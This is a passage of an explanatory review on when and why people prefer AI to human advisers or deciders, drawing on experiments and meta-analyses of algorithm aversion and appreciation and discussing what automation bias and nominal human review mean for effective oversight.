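# When and why people prefer AI to humans, and what that does to human oversight

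## What does it mean to prefer an AI, and what does oversight ask of people?

Researchers in psychology, economics and human–computer interaction study when and why people prefer AI to humans, which includes choosing, trusting or following a machine where a person could do the same work. This matters for AI governance because many safeguards depend on a person checking the machine, and whatever draws the public towards AI can also influence that person.

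AI can serve people, advise them, or do work that they check. It *serves* a passenger who orders a driverless taxi although a car with a driver is just as near. It does the whole job, and nobody asks her to judge its turns. It *advises* a patient who describes his chest pain to a chatbot before he calls a doctor, and he still has to decide what to do. A clerk in a benefits office *checks* it when she reviews decisions it has drafted, each of which takes effect only when she approves it. If she misses an error, somebody else may lose a benefit. Saying that all three people trust AI is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't distinguish their roles.

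### Why a preference need not carry over

Liking AI in one role is weak evidence that a person will like it in another, partly because the roles involve different kinds of decisions. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, distinguish tasks that people delegate, such as driving, from tasks on which they cooperate with a system. A passenger decides whether to trust the car as a whole, while someone using decision support has to decide whether to trust the system in each case.

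Suppose an AI gets 97 decisions in 100 right and the available human gets 90. A customer who picks the AI every time has chosen well. A clerk who approves everything the AI drafts also ends up with 97 right, but she has added nothing, because her employer pays her to catch the other three.

The role can also change the attitude. Honeycutt and colleagues showed participants a simulated system that detects objects in images. Some participants only marked whether each answer was right, while others corrected it by adjusting the box around the object. Those who adjusted boxes thought the system less accurate and trusted it less, though its real accuracy never changed. The effect did not appear when the task was to adjust a list of words that best identify a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. So the work of fixing plain errors may sour people on a system that a customer would be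 happy with. (This is poor evidence about a clerk in her third year with a system that is nearly always right, who has very little to fix.)

In practice the roles overlap. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects cases in which a person checked a system only nominally. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases like this, where a person formally makes a decision that the system has largely made already. The EDPS also recounts that the British healthcare regulator found cases in which Babylon Health's symptom chatbot missed serious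 conditions such as heart attacks. Where no clinician reviews the chatbot's answers, the patient has to check them, usually without the knowledge to do so.

### Trust, preference and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a choice or an action, and much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

Strictly, trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, takes this definition from Lee and See, who studied trust in automation. Preference is a choice, or a disposition to choose, between an AI and a human. Reliance is behaviour, so anyone who acts on an AI's output relies on it, whatever they feel about it.

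People can easily rely on an AI without trusting it much. The patient may have little trust in the chatbot and still ask it first, because it is free and answers at three in the morning. The clerk may distrust the AI and approve its drafts anyway, because her quota leaves no time for anything else. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not highly trust.

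There is also experimental evidence for the gap. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) had people forecast geopolitical events with advice from different sources. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own first forecast and how confident the adviser was. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* reports a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. The consumers with the largest predicted response to the advice were less likely to ask for it, so requests for the algorithm were a poor guide to whom it could influence.

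Researchers distinguish two kinds of preference by how they learn of them. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, in a survey or an imagined scenario. A revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has real consequences for them, as when a rider pays for a robotaxi. Revealed preference is usually the better guide to behaviour, but it doesn't show people's reasons. Researchers can see that a passenger took a robotaxi at a certain price and waiting time, but not whether she likes machines or dislikes small talk. The clerk may have no revealed preference, because her employer bought the AI. An observer can see only how she relies on it.

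### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure preference is to have participants choose a human or an AI for a task, such as making a forecast, and count the choices. The results can be hard to interpret because they depend on which human the AI is compared with. If people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, a low score for the algorithm may only reflect their high opinion of themselves. If they choose between an algorithm and a doctor, they may reasonably believe that the doctor is better. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) raises both objections to earlier work and addresses them by comparing a machine adviser with a human adviser whose advice is equally good.

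Researchers can test whether people prefer AI by changing only the label on a text or number. Everyone sees the same content, but half the participants read that it came from a person and half that it came from an algorithm. They then rate it or use it. The design's strength is that any difference between the groups must come from what they believe about the source. Its limit is that a label leaves out much of what makes real AI appealing or off-putting, such as its speed or price.

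A finer measure of use is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. The participant moved 20 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Staying at 100 gives 0 and adopting 140 gives 1. Overshooting to 150 gives 1.25 and backing away to 90 gives −0.25; Logg and colleagues set such values to 1 and 0 respectively. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case yields no information.

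A low weight does not by itself show a dislike of machines. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, a participant who wants to be accurate should generally average their own estimate with the adviser's, which means a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward the advice, even when the adviser is human. The useful measure is therefore the difference in weight between advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and advice labelled as coming from people. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and all received the advice "163 pounds" (the true figure was 164). The average weight of advice was 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people.

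Researchers often use Cohen's d to compare such gaps across studies with different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around their group's average. Here the gap of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.36 give d = 0.42 in the algorithm's favour. A negative d means people preferred the human.

Averages of this kind can mislead. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice-taking studies, including that of Logg and colleagues, and found that the weights fell into three clusters. Many people either kept their own estimate or adopted the advice entirely, while others averaged the two. A mean weight of 0.5 could therefore describe a group in which everyone compromises or one in which half ignore the machine and half obey it, and these cases have very different implications for oversight.

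The choice of measure may reverse a finding. In some forecasting tasks, people preferred algorithmic forecasts before they saw how forecasts turned out and human forecasts afterwards. Studies of another kind of task reported the opposite. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that the difference came from the measures rather than the tasks, because one group of studies had asked people to choose and the other had measured how they took advice.

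None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. In the photograph experiment the advice was nearly perfect, so people who relied on it more made better guesses. If the advice had been 220 pounds, relying on it as much would have been a mistake. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. To avoid both, people need to tell good output from bad in each case, so that their trust is calibrated to the AI's reliability. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that took account of whether the AI was right when measuring reliance, and 20 of them tested novices. That evidence includes few people like the clerk, who knows her field and sees the same system every day.

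### What a working check requires

Organisations place the person who checks an AI in one of two positions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each AI decision or action before it takes effect; the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly. With a human *on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. (Machine-learning papers, including the one by Honeycutt and colleagues, also use "in the loop" in a different sense, for people whose corrections help to train a model.) A bored reviewer in the loop still has to click "approve", whereas one on the loop lets everything through by doing nothing.

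In either position, a check works only if four things hold:

- the reviewer looks at the case;
- the reviewer can recognise an error;
- the reviewer is willing to overrule the AI;
- the reviewer has the power to overrule it.

The list closely follows *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has self-control (including attention to the task), "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what she could do about it), fitting intentions and causal power. They admit that "enough" and "fitting" are vague, but defend this because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of each. An inspector can use the conditions to decide where to look for a fault, but they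 don't specify how much of each is sufficient.

The cases that the EDPS collects show how each can fail. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone instead of the road. Failures of recognition are harder to see. An organisation often installs a system because it does the job better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to say when the system is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983.

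Willingness was missing in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. By the EDPS's account, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices. But management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Milder pressures can also reduce willingness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass, and that a hiring manager who must also check that a hiring tool is fair has two aims that can conflict.

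People may have the formal power to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Advisers were already checking less closely and were less able to recognise errors, because their workloads were heavy and the outputs were hard to assess.

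Sterz and colleagues conclude from their analysis that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who lacks any one of them is not responsible for an error she signs, even if hers is the only signature on the file.

How often a reviewer intervenes does not measure how well the check works. A clerk who overrules every draft decision catches all the errors but also rejects all the good decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of people who work with AI must score both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone.

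Automation bias threatens looking and willingness in particular. It is the tendency to accept automated output and to discount, or never seek, evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bengio and colleagues describe two forms, overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on its wrong advice. When the output is wrong, this tendency results in overreliance. It doesn't require a preference for AI, since a clerk who would rather work with a human colleague can still accept a system's output unchecked when busy. Sterz and colleagues add that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks.

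The law already covers parts of this. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These provisions help overseers recognise problems and give them the power to intervene. The article's only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In British law on data processing by law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) has, since February 2026, treated a decision as based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a police clerk approves draft decisions without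 reading them, the law could therefore treat those decisions as fully automated.

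## Are people averse to algorithms or drawn to them?

People can be either, depending largely on what they have seen the algorithm do and which human they compare it with. The term "algorithm aversion" spread from a 2015 paper in which people abandoned a statistical model that was outperforming them. In 2019 other researchers found that people gave advice more weight because it came from an algorithm, and they called this "algorithm appreciation". These findings need not conflict, because the two studies put people in different situations, and a person who checks an AI may be in either one.

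### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet money on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In one, 361 participants in a university laboratory played an MBA admissions officer. They read real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's performance as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a model on the same data and told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had put it together.

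Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one. A second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then faced ten forecasts that each paid a dollar if they came within five percentiles of the truth. They chose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

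In every group, participants would have earned more on average by betting on the model's forecasts than on their own ($1.78 versus $1.38). The model's forecasts correlated with real outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

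In case the model's lead had been too small to notice, Dietvorst and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, on a task where the model was far ahead. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger, so fondness for one's own forecasts was not the only cause. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human forecaster perform, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even these people bet on the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

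The confidence ratings suggest that this happens because people lose confidence in the model after watching it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the admissions model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 after practice, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who had watched the model were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

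Some of the confidence that people lost in the model had been unrealistic. In the larger airline experiment, control participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. Participants who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high. It was reasonable to expect fewer exact rankings, but not to bet against the model, because its rankings were still much closer than the participants' own.

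The effect is also smaller than the word "aversion" suggests. Among participants in that experiment who expected the model to make more exact predictions than they would, 55 per cent of those who had seen it err still bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform.

### The same advice under another label

Logg and colleagues kept the advice constant and changed only its label. In the photograph experiment, people gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The researchers then tried tasks that seem less and less suitable for a machine. When 215 people forecast the positions of songs in the American pop chart, the average weight of advice was 0.37 under the algorithm label and 0.21 under the human one. When 286 people predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, it was 0.38 and 0.26. The advice in each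 case was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either way.

Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 academic researchers, many recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, and asked them to predict the result. Accurate predictions gave the researchers a better chance of winning a $100 prize. On average, they wrongly predicted that participants would give more weight to the human advice.

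Part of the effect may be that people take the word "algorithm" as a sign of good advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, found that people move 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggests low quality and 48 per cent when it suggests high quality. That 16-point gap is about as large as the gaps Logg and colleagues produced by changing the label.

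People can show algorithm appreciation in this sense and still rely on the algorithm too little, which the field calls underreliance. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of those 314, picked at random. For the best accuracy, participants should have moved their estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They actually moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's and 34 per cent towards the algorithm's. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but this was 66 percentage points below the most accurate weight for the algorithm, compared with 26 points below for the person.

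### How both results can be true

Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how the advice turned out. Neither did Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, whose members either preferred the model or were about evenly split. The two papers therefore found similar results when people had no feedback on the advice. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when its experiments concern how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. The complaint is fair, although Dietvorst and colleagues encouraged the broader reading by writing that experts and laypeople "remain resistant to using algorithms" in many fields.

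People's preference for an algorithm also depends on which human it is compared with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had not seen the model perform. When the choice was between the model's estimate and their own, 66 per cent picked the model. When it was between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88 per cent did. Both groups had the same confidence in the model, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's. An experimenter who offered only the first choice would have attributed those 22 percentage points to distrust of machines.

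Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar when they varied the payment rule. Participants who were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within five, bet on the model less often. They were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves.

Expertise can have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals four questions. One was the photograph task, and the other three asked for the probability of future events, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. On the three forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people.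 When it came from an algorithm, the public was more accurate because the professionals had mostly ignored the advice.

This is only suggestive evidence about expert reviewers. The two samples differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men), and the advice on one of the three forecasts was badly off, giving a 12 per cent chance to something that happened. Also, a professional who sticks to her own view loses accuracy when the algorithm is right but gains it when the algorithm is wrong, so the stubbornness that is a fault in someone taking advice may be useful in a reviewer.

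A reviewer's opinion of a system may also depend on whether she learns how its decisions turned out. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they do not see the algorithms err. A benefits clerk who never learns which of the decisions she approved were wrong is in roughly the same position as their control group, whose members expected the model to perform far better than it could.

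### Pooling hundreds of comparisons

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies on a common scale, here Cohen's *d*, where a positive value means that people preferred the AI. Two large ones appeared in 2025. One of them, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues), pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Under its proposed Capability–Personalization Framework, people's preference depends on whether they think AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether they think the task requires attention to the particular person. Where AI seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary, the average effect was *d* = 0.27. In all other cases it was −0.50.

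MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does both at least as well as people, because they want someone to consider their own case. They also prefer humans for running an experiment with human participants, a task that needs little personalization but that AI has not yet been shown to do well.

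Personalization is the more informative part of the framework, since it is not surprising that people prefer AI where it seems better. One analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the tasks at the middle of the scales for capability and personalization. Among tasks where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.20 if little personalization was necessary and −0.36 if a lot was. When the researchers replaced personalization with a rating of how emotional the task was, the averages for tasks where AI seemed capable were 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. On these figures, people mind capable AI when a task calls for treating them as individuals, and not simply when it involves emotions.

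One weakness of the measurements is that independent coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI is at each task and how much personalization the task needs. A single rating for a task like "forecasting student success" can't capture changes in a participant's opinion of the AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) presents the framework as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers, but Dietvorst and colleagues' participants in 2015 all faced the same kinds of task, and their choices differed according to what they had seen. To explain that result, the framework needs the added assumption that seeing errors lowers a person's own estimate of the AI's capability.

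The framework also leaves a lot of variation unexplained. After the researchers removed eight outlying results, the average for tasks in the AI's favour was still 0.27, with an 80 per cent prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.67. So a new study of such a task could easily find a mild preference for humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, analysed 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants to find out what makes consumers resist AI. The average effect was *d* = −0.21, a small preference for humans. Their published tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, give two intervals. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.29 to −0.14, shows how precisely the average is estimated. The prediction interval, from −1.20 to 0.78, is the range in which the true effect in one new comparison would probably fall.

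Suppose one person rates an AI and another rates a human doing the same job. If ratings follow a bell curve, the AI gets the higher rating about 44 times in 100 at the average effect of *d* = −0.21, about 20 times at −1.20, and about 71 times at 0.78. So an organisation that knows only the average cannot tell whether its own customers will strongly avoid its AI or clearly prefer it. The interval from −1.20 to 0.78 is this wide because true effects vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.5, more than twice the size of the average. If true effects also follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI.

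Some of the spread comes from whether the human was an expert. The average was −0.27 in the 355 of 440 comparisons where the human was an expert, and 0.01 where the human was not. The overall average of −0.21 therefore depends partly on how often experimenters compared AI with experts.

The tables also help to separate aversion in the strict sense from a sensible choice of the better performer. When the AI performed worse than the human, the average effect was −0.53, as expected if people choose the better performer. When they performed equally well, it was −0.23, which is real aversion because no difference in quality justified preferring the human. When the AI performed better, the average was −0.11 and not reliably different from zero. But 275 of the 440 effects aren't coded for relative performance, and in those cases participants who preferred the human may simply have believed, perhaps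 correctly, that the human was better.

### Acting on advice and handing over the task

People may judge an AI's output differently when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate content, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote or had little to do with them. For instance, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human when they did not have to act, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended.

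The preference for humans was found among consumers deciding for themselves, and it may not extend to people who decide about others all day. A clerk who approves benefit decisions, for example, is dealing with somebody else's money, and the preference weakened when personal relevance was low. Having to decide may therefore not make the clerk warier of AI, though it would help oversight if it did.

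Other meta-analyses only partly confirm that people favour humans more when they act. Qin and colleagues' results support this, since they found stronger appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. But in Zehnle and colleagues' tables, the preference for humans is weaker in studies that measured behaviour (an average of −0.14) than in the rest (−0.23), though the difference is not statistically significant.

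Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies and found an average effect of −0.15, where negative values are less favourable to AI. Attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) hardly differed at first, but after controlling for other features of the studies, behaviour was 0.27 less favourable to AI than attitudes were.

They were mainly interested in whether people treat AI as a tool, which they judge by its usefulness, or as an agent, which they judge somewhat as they would a person. ("Agent" here is not limited to AI that edits files and runs commands, and includes a chatbot if people respond to it socially.) Acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out a task than when it only gave advice. Zehnle and colleagues' tables show a similar pattern, with an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy.

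Li and colleagues also tested whether acceptance depended on how much users took part in the AI's work or oversaw it, and found no effect. So people seem to care whether the AI or a human makes the final decision, but there is no sign that they prefer an AI that involves them more before that point. The estimate rests on 44 effects with high user involvement, and it compares different studies that may have differed in other ways. Still, it gives companies little commercial reason to build human checks into a product in the hope of pleasing customers.

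Like Qin and colleagues, they found that perceived capability affects acceptance, which was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans. It was about 0.2 lower when a task involved moral judgement or sensitive personal data. People also accepted general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT more readily than specialised ones.

### Is the aversion fading?

The average preference for humans has weakened over two decades of studies. Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effects by year of publication and by whether the original researchers had measured judgements of performance or competence, feelings, or behaviour. The table shows the average *d* for each group.

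| Published | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Judgements of competence moved steadily from a clear preference for humans to no preference. Feelings and behaviour also became less negative after 2019, but each remained reliably below zero. People in the latest studies therefore thought the AI was as competent as the human but liked it somewhat less. The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* describes aversion as "approaching a null-effect in most recent years", which is accurate for judgements of competence. Across all responses, however, the average from 2020 onwards is −0.12, small but statistically different from zero.

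The early rows are weak evidence because only 14 effects in the whole collection date from before 2010, and 29 from 2010 to 2014. The apparent jump in negative feelings between those periods may come from a few unusual studies. The "behaviour" category is also loose. The researchers coded the outcome as actual behaviour in only 67 of its 131 effects, so about half of the category is presumably people's statements of what they intend to do.

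A trend across studies is also weaker evidence than repeated measurement of the same thing. Researchers in 2008 and in 2022 tested different systems on different tasks, so some of the change may reflect what they chose to study. Li and colleagues partly deal with this by holding features of the AI, task and participants constant. They still found an upward trend of 0.02 a year, or 0.2 over a decade, which is about as large as the average aversion in either meta-analysis.

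All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Zehnle and colleagues label their last period "2020–2025", but its newest articles are from 2023, and the newest that Qin and colleagues included are from 2022. Experiments take time to publish, so most of the participants must have answered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They were judging a description of an "algorithm" or an assistant much weaker than today's. Zehnle and colleagues have opened a "living" version of their collection to which other researchers can add new results.

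A more recent meta-analysis, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers one industry and describes tourists' attitude to AI as conditional acceptance. Resistance was stronger in luxury and high-stakes travel. It weakened, or even turned into a preference for AI, in standardised hotels and in very embarrassing situations, where travellers value a machine's inability to judge them. Parts of the literature therefore still showed aversion in 2026, but this meta-analysis does not extend the time trend.

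If the trend has continued, the typical person should now judge AI's competence favourably, but this is a guess because the data end in 2023. The gap between judgement and feeling could have closed since then, or it could have persisted because people want things other than competence from a human.

### Robots and realism

The meta-analyses disagree about robots. In Zehnle and colleagues' tables, people reacted far worse to robots (an average of −0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24) or assistants (−0.22). Qin and colleagues, however, found stronger appreciation for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms.

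The −0.83 rests on 13 effects, 3 per cent of the collection. They are consistent enough for the result to be statistically significant, but a few kinds of robot or task could easily dominate so small a group. Peng and colleagues agree with Zehnle and colleagues, at least for tourism, where they found stronger aversion to AI with a body or a very human-like manner. Qin and colleagues' finding concerns how strong appreciation is where it occurs, so it and Zehnle and colleagues' result could both hold if people welcome robots for impersonal jobs that robots do well and dislike them elsewhere. No one has tested that explanation on a common set of studies, so for now it would be unwise to assume that giving an AI a body makes people trust it more or less.

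The evidence on human likeness is almost as unsettled. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.38 lower for AI that looked or talked like a human, based on 18 effects for such AI. Zehnle and colleagues' 49 effects for humanlike AI averaged −0.07, compared with −0.23 for AI without human features. That difference was in the opposite direction from Li and colleagues' result, but it was not significant.

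A more important dispute is whether aversion is partly an artefact of the laboratory. Zehnle and colleagues argue that it is, reporting in their abstract "overall shrinking effect sizes with greater ecological validity", meaning that aversion is weaker in studies that resemble real life. But their tables, which compare features of realism one at a time, give this claim little support. The average effect was −0.25 in field settings and −0.21 elsewhere, so aversion was, if anything, slightly stronger in the field. It was also stronger in studies that showed people something richer than text (−0.26, against −0.20 for text alone). Aversion was weaker in studies that paid people according to their choices (−0.16 against −0.22) and in studies that measured behaviour. None of these differences is statistically significant.

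Realism could still make a difference, despite the lack of a significant result. Only 21 effects come from field settings, so the true field average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to slightly above zero. An analysis that combined several weak tendencies might also find a clear one. Li and colleagues found that extra incentives had a strong effect, raising acceptance of AI by 0.36 when other features were held constant. They found no difference between real and hypothetical settings, but only seven of their effects came from real ones. Money may therefore reduce aversion, but these collections contain too few real settings to show whether daily life does too.

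In Zehnle and colleagues' tables, the average did depend on whether participants saw both the AI and the human. It was −0.38 when the same participants evaluated both and −0.19 when each participant saw only one. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation in studies where each participant saw only one. A side-by-side comparison may remind people of what they would give up by choosing the machine. Even so, 39 of the 52 people whom Logg and colleagues offered a direct choice of adviser for the photograph task chose the algorithm. Many people who meet an AI in practice never see the two options together, such as a caller who reaches a chatbot where a receptionist used to answer. An average from direct comparisons may therefore overstate how much they mind the AI.

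## Why do people choose the AI when they do?

People choose an AI when it seems to do the job better, which is the capability half of the capability–personalization framework. But they also choose it because they expect it to be neutral, because it won't think less of them, or because they can adjust what it produces. Some choose it because it will do things they would rather not be seen doing. These reasons matter for oversight because they affect whether someone's choice of an AI is evidence that the AI is good. A patient's choice of a chatbot is some evidence if she picked it because it has diagnosed her correctly before, but not if she picked it because her rash embarrasses her.

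### A neutral decider

People may choose an algorithm to decide about them because it applies the same procedure to everyone, whereas a human can favour some people over others. If so, they should choose it more often when the human has an opportunity to be biased. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested this prediction with 212 people, nearly all students, from a subject pool in Hamburg.

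Most participants first earned tokens through a coin toss (luck), counting zeros against the clock (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then put them in pairs and asked each person who should redistribute the pair's tokens. One option was a human with no stake in the result, whose only instruction was to "make a fair decision". The other was an algorithm based on a survey of 506 people's views of what was fair. For example, 76 per cent of those surveyed had left the tokens alone when one person had earned 100 by effort and the other none, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 per cent. If the pair disagreed, the decision-maker was picked at random. Everyone chose six times, with changing partners.

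To create an opportunity for bias, the researchers first had everyone, including the human deciders, pick the nicer of two paintings. In other experiments, even a choice this trivial has led people to favour those who chose the same way. In some sessions the choices stayed secret, while in others the pair and the decider all saw one another's choices.

Participants chose the algorithm 63.25 per cent of the time when the paintings were secret and 63.89 per cent when they were not. Even those who shared the human decider's taste when their partner did not, and so could hope for a favour, chose the algorithm 63 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan conclude that impartiality does not explain the preference. Although participants didn't act on the risk of bias when they chose, they had noticed it, since those who saw the paintings rated the decisions about a third of a point lower for fairness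 and satisfaction on seven-point scales.

I would expect a shared taste in paintings to be a weak test, though.

The human deciders showed no sign of favouring their own group, and a woman applying to a panel of men may have more reason to fear bias than these participants did. The pairs also had opposed interests whether or not they saw the paintings. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi (2025) found that consumers are less averse to algorithms when they decide jointly than when they decide alone, because they care more about neutrality. People were more likely to use an algorithm when their goals differed from their partner's. If the Hamburg pairs also wanted a neutral decider because their interests were opposed, they would have chosen the algorithm more often in both conditions, so comparing the conditions could not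 reveal this effect.

Participants liked the algorithm's decisions less than the human ones. With the content of the decision held constant, they rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and satisfaction. Getting the decider they had asked for made no difference to these ratings. The algorithm drew its answer separately for each type of token, so 13 per cent of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points lower for fairness, whoever made them. They saw no decisions until they had made all six choices, so the 63 per cent measures only what they expected of the algorithm.

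Expectations like these can shift without any new information about the AI. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from an AI recruiter and from a human one when applying for a public-sector job. A random half answered about AI first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, both orders favoured the AI, because people who had just considered AI worried more about human recruiters, while people who had just considered humans worried less about AI.

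The survey measured worry, not choice, and with 11,000 respondents even a very small shift can be statistically significant. But respondents learned nothing about any actual recruiting system between the two questions. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that the shift can happen even if the AI is biased. He adds that anyone who wants the public to accept a system could dwell on human failings instead of showing that the system is fair.

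### Nobody there to judge

Getting good advice can require an embarrassing admission. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang on whether this embarrassment draws people to AI. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. For some the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human unless its cause was embarrassing.

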